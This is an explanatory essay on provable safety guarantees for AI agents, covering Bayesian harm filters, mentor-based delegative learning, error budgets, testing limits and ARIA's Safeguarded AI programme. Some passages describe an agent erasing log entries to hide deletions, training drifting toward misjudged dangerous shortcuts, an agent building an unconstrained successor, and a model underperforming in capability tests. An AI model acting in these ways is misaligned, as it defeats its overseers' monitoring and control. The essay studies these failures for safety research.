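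The draft is therefore right about harm, though not about the posterior. For data that are not independent, Bengio and colleagues offer no fallback of either kind. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, much as people imagine what could go wrong without modelling the whole world. Such bounds would answer the objection more directly, but nobody could use them until someone worked out what a partial theory has to get right.

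### Harm that nobody records

The posterior depends on what the agent observes, which may be only a record of harm. Suppose an agent can delete customers' files, and a log lists every deletion. Harm occurs when the agent deletes a file under one theory, and when a deletion appears in the log under another. As long as the log is accurate, both theories predict the same observations, so more data cannot change the ratio between their posteriors.

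The two theories disagree about an action that deletes a file and also erases its entry from the log. The deletion theory predicts certain harm, while the log theory predicts none. If the log theory has 99.9% of the posterior and the deletion theory has 0.1%, the average risk is 0.1%, so a filter that applies a 1% threshold to the average would allow the action. The credible-set filter would block it for any α up to 0.001, because the deletion theory would still be in the set. This is an advantage of using the most pessimistic theory.

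The filter has to catch the first attempt at a hidden deletion. If the agent deletes a file and the log shows nothing, the observation fits the log theory and contradicts the deletion theory, which may then drop out of the set. Further hidden deletions would then not be harmful under any remaining theory. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because the "true" theory in the proof is the one that generates the observations, which is the log theory once the log is wrong.

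Bengio and colleagues suggest that a theory of real harm could also count tampering with the record as harmful. If α is small enough, that theory will probably stay in the credible set as long as the record is accurate, so the filter can block the first attempt to tamper. But a log can also fail by accident, for example when a disk is full. The missing entries would count against the deletion theory in the same way, even if the filter had blocked every attempt to tamper.

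## Irreversible mistakes and the need for outside help

A filter that blocks dangerous actions is useful only if the agent has something safe to do instead. Suppose an agent must open one of two doors. One door is fatal, and nothing the agent has observed shows which. If the credible set contains both possibilities, the Bayesian filter blocks both doors, so the agent has no permitted action.

### Two doors

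Whether the left or the right door is fatal, the agent sees the same thing until it opens one, so it opens the left door with the same probability q in both cases, however much computing power it has. It dies with probability q if the left door is fatal and 1 − q if the right door is. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. With ten doors of which only one is safe, every rule for choosing a door has at least a 90% risk of death for some position of the safe door.

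Waiting in front of the doors helps only if the agent knows that waiting is safe. Otherwise, for all the agent knows, waiting is as dangerous as opening a door. A prior that assigns 99% probability to the left door being safe would also help, but only if whoever chose the prior had grounds for it.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version with rewards. One action earns a reward of 1 at every step, the other leads to a trap where the reward is always 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Learning theory usually measures performance by regret, which is how much less reward the agent earns than a benchmark such as the best policy. A learner counts as successful if its average regret per step tends to zero. No learner can achieve this in both possible worlds, because a wrong first choice loses 1 unit of reward at every later step.

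Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and describe three ways around it. Most theory assumes the agent can recover from every mistake, for example because someone resets it after each episode. A less obvious variant judges the agent only against what was still possible after its earlier mistakes. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

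Another solution is to give the agent knowledge in advance, such as a rover's safe starting area or Baheri and Wei's assumption that HALT is safe. The remaining option is to let the agent ask someone who knows more.

### An adviser who avoids every trap

In Kosoy's method, the agent can act or delegate a step to an adviser. The adviser's action affects the world just as the agent's would, and the agent sees the action and its result. The theorem assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and in every state takes the best long-term action with at least some probability p. An adviser who chose at random between safe actions could meet both conditions, so the agent can become much better than its adviser.

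The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing the world and the adviser's habits. It periodically picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the adviser. As long as the true hypothesis remains, the agent takes only actions that the real adviser might have taken, so none leads into a trap.

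The agent starts with N hypotheses and discards any whose probability falls below a threshold η. Each time, the probability that the discarded hypothesis is true is below η, and the agent can discard at most N − 1 hypotheses. By the union bound, the probability that it ever discards the true one is at most (N − 1)η. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, this bound is 0.9% on average over the ten possible worlds. In any one of them, the probability of error could be up to ten times higher, or 9%.

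The theorem itself limits regret. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, by a factor γ per step, so the agent in effect plans over a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. If regret is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is at most

C · ( N⁶ · ln N · (1/p + A) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ) )^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions, t measures the cost of mistakes that are not fatal, and C is an unspecified constant. Halving this bound requires a horizon 16 times as long, over which the agent delegates about twice as often. With ten hypotheses, two actions, p = 0.1, t = 0 and C = 1, the bound is vacuous for horizons below about 28 million steps.

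The assumption about the adviser is strong. If a disaster is already approaching, even waiting may destroy long-term value, so the adviser would have to know how to stop the disaster. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) allows for states in which the adviser and the reward signal become unreliable, but requires that the adviser never lead the agent into one. Kosoy calls this requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world" and notes that it rules out using the method to prevent catastrophes that the adviser can't already avoid.

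In a comment on that post, Michael Cohen objected that the theorem seemed to apply only to worlds where the agent can always get back to where it was, because the proof discards states that the agent cannot reach from the start. The objection fails because the proof keeps traps, which are states that the agent can reach but then cannot leave.

### Never being the first to cause something

Kosoy assumes a finite list of hypotheses, each with finitely many states. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of world models, whose predictions may depend on the entire history. The agent selects models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until they hold a fraction β of the total posterior. This set is much like the credible set of Bengio and colleagues. The agent then follows the policy with the highest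 worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

An agent this pessimistic would explore very little, so it has a mentor. The agent estimates how well the mentor would do under a randomly drawn model, and defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random amount. It also defers if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

The safety theorem covers any event E that is simple enough for a program to recognise within set limits on time and memory. Over the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that the agent never causes E before it has happened at least once is at least

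1 − (1 − β) / w

Here w is the prior weight of a model I'll call the doomed copy. This model is identical to the true world until E happens, and all its rewards are zero after that.

Until E happens, the true model and its doomed copy predict the same observations, so the data can't change the ratio between their weights. The true model's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, by the same kind of inequality that Bengio and colleagues use. The doomed copy therefore stays among the models that the agent considers if β is close enough to 1. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either prefers another action or defers to the mentor.

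The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it, but the guarantee depends on extreme pessimism. If the doomed copy has a prior weight of one in a million, a failure parameter of 5% requires β = 99.999995%.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. They give no convergence rate for either result, so the agent might need help for any length of time.

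The theorem also covers only the action that completes the event. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives twice as much reward, so the agent learns to choose it more often. An observer who sees only the choices will eventually become 99% sure that the coin is biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. If the theorem covers this event, the mentor will usually make the final choice that convinces the observer, but the agent's earlier choices will have supplied most of the evidence. A mentor who is safe when acting alone may not be safe when taking over from an agent partway through.

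### Making novelty expensive

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* describes a simpler agent with explicit rates. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose.

A mentor chooses the next action whenever the agent's expected value is −1 or less. If the agent assigns probability x to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)x. With L = 999, the agent therefore defers to the mentor whenever x is at least 0.2%.

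The mentor only needs to know one safe action in the current situation, whereas a human overseer who vetoes the agent's mistakes has to recognise every dangerous action.

Novelty has a precise meaning here. A moment is novel if a short program could read the history and stop at exactly that moment, for example "stop the first time someone deletes a backup". The agent's prior includes worlds in which rewards collapse at any moment that such a program can pick out, and shorter programs get more weight. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event, the agent's own policy never causes that event before a mentor does, provided that

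L ≥ 2^(K + c)

for some constant c. This holds with certainty, so the theorem needs no δ, and it has no time limit. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, it doesn't depend on how complex the true world is.

However, each extra bit doubles the required L, and the limit on requests for help grows with L. Over the agent's lifetime, the expected number of handovers for safety is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

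where w is now the prior weight of the true world. For K + c = 20, γ = 0.99 and a true world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this is about 73 billion. The real number could be much lower, but 20 bits is less than three characters of text.

Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, a mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3) and stays in control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, a mentor is in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth.

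In return, the agent performs about as well as its best mentor at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The comparison starts from the agent's current state, so an agent already trapped in an irrecoverably bad state would still meet this standard. The safety theorem has to rule out that case separately.

The agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If an outcome takes more skill than any mentor has, the agent may never reach it either. The agent might also build a successor that lacks its constraints, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior includes every computable world.

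### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian inference, which is often impractical in complex worlds. At each step, the agent faces a situation described by n numbers and can act on its own or ask a mentor for help. It never learns how risky its actions were. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for T steps is the product of its chances at each step. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over those T steps minus the agent's, so if the mentor's chance is 99.9% and the regret is 2 percentage points, the agent's chance is 97.9%.

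A mentor alone is not enough, even if advice carries over between similar situations. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the range of situations into many sections and use an independent coin toss to decide which action is safe in each. Advice about one section therefore gives no information about the others. A wrong action is harmless at the edge of a section and most dangerous in the middle, though the danger is always small.

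Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and each wrong action has at most a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks the mentor for help 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. This is the two-door problem repeated thousands of times, with a small risk each time. In the worst case, if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help approaches zero as the number of steps T grows, the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

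The positive theorem therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent predicts what the mentor would do. It asks the mentor at random times, to improve its predictions, and whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the predicted action.

The agent acts without asking only if the mentor has taken the same action in a situation at most a distance r away. The action can then be at most L · r riskier than the mentor's choice, where L is the maximum rate at which borrowed advice becomes less safe with distance. The agent doesn't need to know L. With L = 0.1, r = 0.01 and an average of 20 wrong predictions, the total added risk is at most 2%.

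The agent uses a smaller r for a longer horizon, so the total added risk tends to zero as T grows. Under random dynamics, by contrast, a longer horizon always meant more risk. The added risk can shrink here because the agent knows T in advance and asks for help more times in total when T is larger, and because regret excludes any risk that the mentor also runs.

The rates depend heavily on n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is T^(−1/(2n + 1)) and the share of steps with a request is T^(−1/(4n + 2)). Over a million steps, these are 1% and 10% for n = 1, and 52% and 72% for n = 10. Reducing the regret to 1% for n = 10 would take 10⁴² steps.

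The 2024 theorem covers only safety, which an agent could achieve without doing anything useful. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended it to agents that must also earn rewards in worlds with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. The average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both tend to zero as the number of steps grows. But with n = 10, halving the upper bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

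| Work | What the theorem limits | Horizon | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy (2019) | reward lost compared with the best policy | about 1/(1 − γ) steps | grow with the fourth root of the horizon |
| Cohen and Hutter | probability that the agent is the first to cause an event | whole lifetime | become rare, at an unknown rate |
| *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* | which events the agent can be the first to cause | whole lifetime | about T^(2/3) · log T for learning, plus a limited number for safety |
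| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor | T steps, fixed in advance | about T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)) |

### Eventually safe, certainly safe and probably safe

Cohen and Hutter's performance result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens in the limit of unlimited time. An asymptotic safety guarantee would mean only that the probability of harm at each step tends to zero, and an agent can meet that condition while still being unacceptably dangerous. Suppose that from step 2 onwards, an agent causes a catastrophe at step t with probability 1/t. Its chance of getting through T steps without a catastrophe is exactly 1/T, or 0.1% for 1,000 steps. If the probability were 1/t² instead, the agent would still have a 50% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe.

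The other extreme is safety over the whole lifetime with probability 1. One argument that no real agent can have this starts with an agent that learns perfectly from its observations what people value. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so they could produce that sequence by chance. The probability is tiny but positive, so the probability of lifetime safety is below 1.

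The sequence has finitely many bits, so if each can flip independently with positive probability, the probability that all the necessary ones flip is also positive. This answers the objection that a possible event can have probability zero, as when someone picks a random number between 0 and 1 and gets exactly 0.5.

The argument is therefore sound but weak, because it doesn't show that the agent will probably fail, even over an unlimited lifetime. If the probability of failure at each step stayed constant, failure would eventually be certain. But an agent with more experience may need more false evidence to change its mind, and then the probability would fall over time. If it fell in proportion to 1/t², for example, where t is the number of steps so far, the total over all time could stay well below 1.

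Over a finite horizon, the probability of a rare event can be negligible. Suppose each bit flips independently with probability 10⁻¹⁵ per second, and a failure requires 100 particular bits to flip in the same second. The probability of this happening within a billion years is about 10⁻¹⁴⁸³. A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ can allow for this failure without any noticeable change in δ.

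A more realistic danger is a flip in a single important bit, such as a setting that turns off the agent's shield. At the same rate, the chance that this bit flips within ten years is about 3 in 10 million for one agent, but 27% for at least one of a million agents. If each computer keeps three copies of the setting and corrects any mismatch every second, the setting changes only if two copies flip in the same second, and the chance of this across all million agents falls to about 10⁻¹⁵. Neither design is safe with probability 1, so measuring how much safer the second is requires a guarantee with a stated δ and horizon.

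## When the assumptions are false

Simultaneous bit flips are an exotic way for a guarantee to fail. A false assumption is a far more likely one. If the assumptions are true, misleading data have a probability of at most δ, and harm despite representative data has a probability of at most ε. If an assumption is false, the theorem limits nothing. By the union bound,

Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(an assumption is false) + δ + ε

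If δ and ε are 0.1% each and there is a 5% chance that an assumption is false, the total is 5.2%. Making δ a thousand times smaller reduces it only to about 5.1%.

Small doubts can add up to a figure like 5%. Baheri and Wei's certificate requires four assumptions to hold and a list of results to be complete. If each of these five conditions has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5%.

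Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the general argument. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

Pr(X) = Pr(X | A) · Pr(A) + Pr(X | not A) · Pr(not A)

If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

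This equation is more exact than the inequality, which counts every false assumption as harm. If a false assumption led to harm only 10% of the time, the total of 5.2% would fall to about 0.7%.

Flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals. They also discuss the safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a US particle accelerator. The analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

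After the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, so the flaw was harmless.

Ord and colleagues divide errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the physicists understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, so the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The model is usually the weak part of safety theorems too, for example when a Bayesian filter's list of theories omits the true one. Calculation errors also happen. For example, Murali and colleagues reported more certified states than their map has cells.

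### Where would the 5% come from?

Nobody has measured the 5%. The probability of a slip can be estimated from a log of moves, but no comparable log records how often the assumptions of safety theorems turn out to be false. One expert might say 0.5% and another 50%. Since this term dominates the total, the result would be little more than an opinion. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea of the risk of disaster if a safety argument is flawed.

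A related objection is that the assumptions are never exactly true. No real tool has perfectly constant probabilities, and researchers sometimes knowingly break an assumption, as with SafeOpt's rule-of-thumb β or the robot experiments of Mestres and colleagues. If the first term is the probability that the assumptions are not exactly true, it is 100% and the inequality is vacuous. Ord and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether a model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the prediction in question. For a certificate, the first term should then be the probability that the assumptions are wrong by enough to make the bound false.

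The lack of data is harder to answer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to draw on either. It argues that rough expert judgement is unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. Leaving the term out amounts to setting it to zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. A mistake in the physics is vastly more likely than that, so the figure is almost useless as an estimate of the actual risk.

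The objection is therefore a reason not to present 5.2% as a measurement, but the inequality is still useful without a measured value. To claim a total risk of at most 1% with δ and ε at 0.1% each, a developer must be at least 99.2% sure that the assumptions are adequate. A regulator can ask what justifies that confidence.

### How assumptions fail

Conditions may change after the data are gathered. Suppose the robot beside the ledge made its 1,000 clean moves in dry weather, and rain raises its slip probability to 2%. The certified limit of 0.3% is then wrong, and more data from dry weather would not have corrected it. A software update can change conditions just as abruptly, for example by making a delete command erase files that it used to move to a recycle bin.

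An attacker may also adapt to the system. Suppose one in 10,000 possible messages tricks a system into recording a confirmation that nobody gave. If all messages are equally likely, the risk is 0.01% per message. An attacker who finds that message can send it every time, raising the risk to 100%. Baheri and Wei's bound covers even the most harmful agent behind the shield, but not an attacker who changes how the tools respond.

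The unsafe set may leave out a real harm, and better statistics won't expose the omission. If the set contains only unauthorised changes to files, an agent can email a confidential file to a stranger without violating the guarantee.

The last danger comes from training, because optimisation pushes the policy towards actions whose risk is underestimated. Suppose an agent has 100,000 possible actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous shortcuts that earn the most reward. The risk estimate is correct for every action except ten of the shortcuts, which it rates as safe.

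1. A tester who tries actions at random meets one of the ten only once in 10,000 attempts, so a test of 1,000 actions will miss them all about 90% of the time.
2. The filter blocks the 990 shortcuts that it correctly rates as dangerous.
3. Training compares the remaining actions by reward, and the ten misjudged shortcuts earn the most.
4. The policy shifts towards those ten until it takes one of them whenever it can.

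The estimate was wrong about only 0.01% of actions, but the trained agent takes those actions almost exclusively. Ordinary reward maximisation is enough to cause this, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

A confidence set that holds for all actions at once prevents this if the errors come from sampling noise. It gives no protection if they come from a missing fact, which Baheri and Wei's test of their abstraction can fail to detect. Limiting how far training can move the policy helps more, because the limit holds whatever caused the errors. Under the rule of Cloete and colleagues, a ratio of at most 1.05 per step means that training can make any 21-step trajectory at most 2.8 times as likely.

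### What testing can add

A test of the whole system doesn't require a correct list of facts or a known Lipschitz constant. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat a complete simulated run as one sample that either succeeds or fails. If k of n independent runs fail, the upper limit on the failure probability is the largest q that satisfies

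Pr(at most k failures in n runs, if each fails with probability q) ≥ δ

This calculation extends the one for the robot beside the ledge to logs that contain failures. With δ = 0.05, five failures in 1,000 runs give an upper limit of about 1% on the failure probability, compared with 0.3% for no failures. The formula does not depend on the number of joints in the robot.

A similar limit on average cost also assumes a known maximum cost per run. Without that maximum, one run in a million could have a cost high enough to dominate the average, and a test would almost certainly not include that run.

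The guarantee assumes that the policy was fixed before the test. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this by imagining 100 identical policies, each with its own test, where the designer picks the one with the lowest upper limit on its failure rate. Suppose each policy fails 4% of the time and gets 100 test runs. Each has a 1.7% chance of finishing its test without a failure, which would give it a false limit of 3%. This 1.7% chance of a false limit is within the 5% that δ allows. But there is an 82% chance that at least one of the 100 policies finishes without a failure, and the designer will then pick a policy with a false limit.

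To correct for choosing among several policies, Vincent and colleagues use a stricter δ for each one, about 0.0005 in this example. A policy with no failures in 100 runs then has a limit of 7.3%, and bringing the limit back to 3% would take 253 runs per policy without a failure. The designer could also test the chosen policy again on new runs, which avoids the correction because the second test includes only one policy.

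Tests can also reduce doubt about an assumption. Suppose an assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and harm occurs only if it is false. If a false assumption would cause harm in one run out of 20, then 100 runs without harm reduce the chance that it is false to about 0.03%. If it would cause harm in one run out of 10,000, then 100 runs without harm reduce the chance only to 4.95%. Testing is therefore good at finding frequent failures, but weak against rare ones and against opponents who have not yet started to adapt.

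### From the simulator to the robot

Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator reproduces the real system exactly, though they acknowledge that it never does in practice. Their theorems also show how much confidence remains when the simulator is inexact. Suppose a policy fails in 0.2% of simulated runs but 1.2% of runs on the real robot. The table shows how often a limit on the failure rate computed from simulated runs, with δ = 0.05, would be too low for the real robot.

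| Simulated runs | Chance that the limit is false for the real robot |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% |
| 300 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

With 100 runs, the limit is at least 3%, which is loose enough to cover the difference between the simulator and the robot. More runs bring the limit closer to the simulator's true value of 0.2%, which is wrong for the robot.

The remedy is to add a margin α, the largest amount by which the real failure probability may exceed the simulated one. With α at one percentage point, 1,000 simulated runs without a failure give a limit of 1.3%, and a million give 1.0003%. More simulation can't reduce the limit below α. Vincent and colleagues tested the margin on a simulated four-legged robot and confirmed that it works. The "real" robot in this test was another simulation with a different spread of starting positions.

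They suggest choosing α from past experience or by comparing simulated and real runs. However, 299 runs on the real robot without a failure would show that its failure probability is at most 1%, without any simulator. Simulation reduces the number of real runs needed only if a margin measured for one policy also holds for others, and that assumption could also be false.

### Failure rates too low to test

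Some systems need far greater reliability than any of these figures. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained why testing alone can't demonstrate this for software, as did Ricky Butler and George Finelli in a separate paper. Demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

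Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate. After watching the system run for some time without failing, the observer should give it only about a 50% chance of running that long again without a failure. A year without failures is therefore good evidence about the next week but poor evidence about the next decade.

Combining several safeguards can lower the failure rate. If two safety arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for this reason. But Butler and Finelli showed that independence has to be assumed for programs written by separate teams, because tests cannot confirm it at such low failure rates. A shield and a monitor that use the same incomplete list of harms will both miss any harm that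 is not on it.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

If testing can't establish very low failure rates, proofs look more attractive. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending them to advanced AI. Their approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification under the world model. Baheri and Wei's certificate has the same structure on a tiny scale, with confidence sets as the world model, an unsafe set and a risk level as the specification, and robust value iteration as the verifier.

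Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as critical as the infrastructure that already has to meet high standards, so they should meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk, they argue, the developer should have to show that a system is safe. On the website of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple writes that when stakes are high, "promising test results aren't enough". In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark goes further and proposes a ban on artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, which he compares to the rules for selling drugs.

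Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal safety proofs will not be available soon for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, and the physical world may not match them. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. Eliminating all software errors would therefore only reduce a 50% failure rate to about 40%.

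Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson thinks that proving a DNA synthesis machine can't produce anything harmful would require simulating the effects of a new virus on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need data about a particular body, and mapping just a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes.

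Even with a valid proof, a buyer would have to check that the machine they receive is the one the proof describes. Someone using a chatbot on a remote server can't check this. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider this a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

### The replies

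Dickson describes advocates as promising a failure rate of 0%, and one reply is that this is a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, answers that the specification can contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on zero failures. The reply is right about the form of the guarantee, since a certificate can allow a failure probability of up to ε = 0.01. But it doesn't answer the objection about the world model, because an upper limit of 1% requires a valid model just as a limit of zero does.

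Another reply, from a commenter on Dickson's post, is that the proposals include machines that can't make *certain* pathogens, which is much easier to prove than that a machine can't make anything harmful. A proof about a fixed list of sequences doesn't require simulating a human body. But the guarantee wouldn't cover a new pathogen, because it wouldn't be on the list.

The world model also doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound over-approximation, which allows everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. The worst-case filters for robots do this by assuming a maximum gust. The dispute is over whether such a model can be broad enough to be true and still narrow enough to be useful. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, defends the approach, partly as a way to handle AI systems that could exploit human psychology.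 A commenter on that post asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model allows for every possible human reaction, no message is provably safe. Users of SafeOpt face the same trade-off when they choose a norm bound.

Monitoring a system for anomalies is useful even when the system has a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and a monitor can detect when observations no longer fit the model. If the warning comes before the harm, monitoring reduces the risk from false assumptions, which δ and ε do not cover. Another critic, who also considers useful over-approximations infeasible, mistakenly argues that a guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

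### The programme in 2026

The main test of these ideas is a £59 million ARIA programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's outputs.

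The plan has changed considerably. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple, then the director, ended an £18 million strand for developing specialised machine learning. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The money now goes to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann has since replaced him as director, and he remains an adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

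The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, with £22 million in funding, that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first round continues. It also says rapid progress has disproved its earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper does little good when a model is openly available, because people can run the model without it.

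ARIA attributes this shift to the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling the world, so it doesn't prove Dickson right. But it moves the programme to the area where his objection is weakest, because the rules of a computer program are known exactly, unlike those of a human body. An earlier US military programme, HACMS, also showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a piloted helicopter.

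Both sides now largely agree that the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions. Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs but expected modelling and specification to remain the bottleneck. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and one part of the programme develops ways for people to check these. In its funding call, ARIA asks for proofs under "clearly stated threat models and assumptions" and has a separate team attack each verified system, which can expose assumptions the proof relies on.

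### What a δ would mean in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) re-examines the foundations of safety cases for the most advanced AI. It cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

A δ could enter that kind of argument through the tests. If a model failed all 300 independent attempts at an attack, its success rate on such attempts would be at most 1% with δ = 0.05. To draw a conclusion about real attackers, the developer would also have to make two assumptions that δ does not cover: that the testers were as skilled and persistent as an attacker, and that the model was not performing below its abilities.

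Evidence about safeguards is often weaker still. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds that how well current measures prevent harm is often uncertain and varies over time and between applications. A single δ for a whole safety case would therefore be hard to justify. A developer who quotes one should at least state which random sample it refers to, what horizon it covers and how likely the remaining assumptions are to fail.
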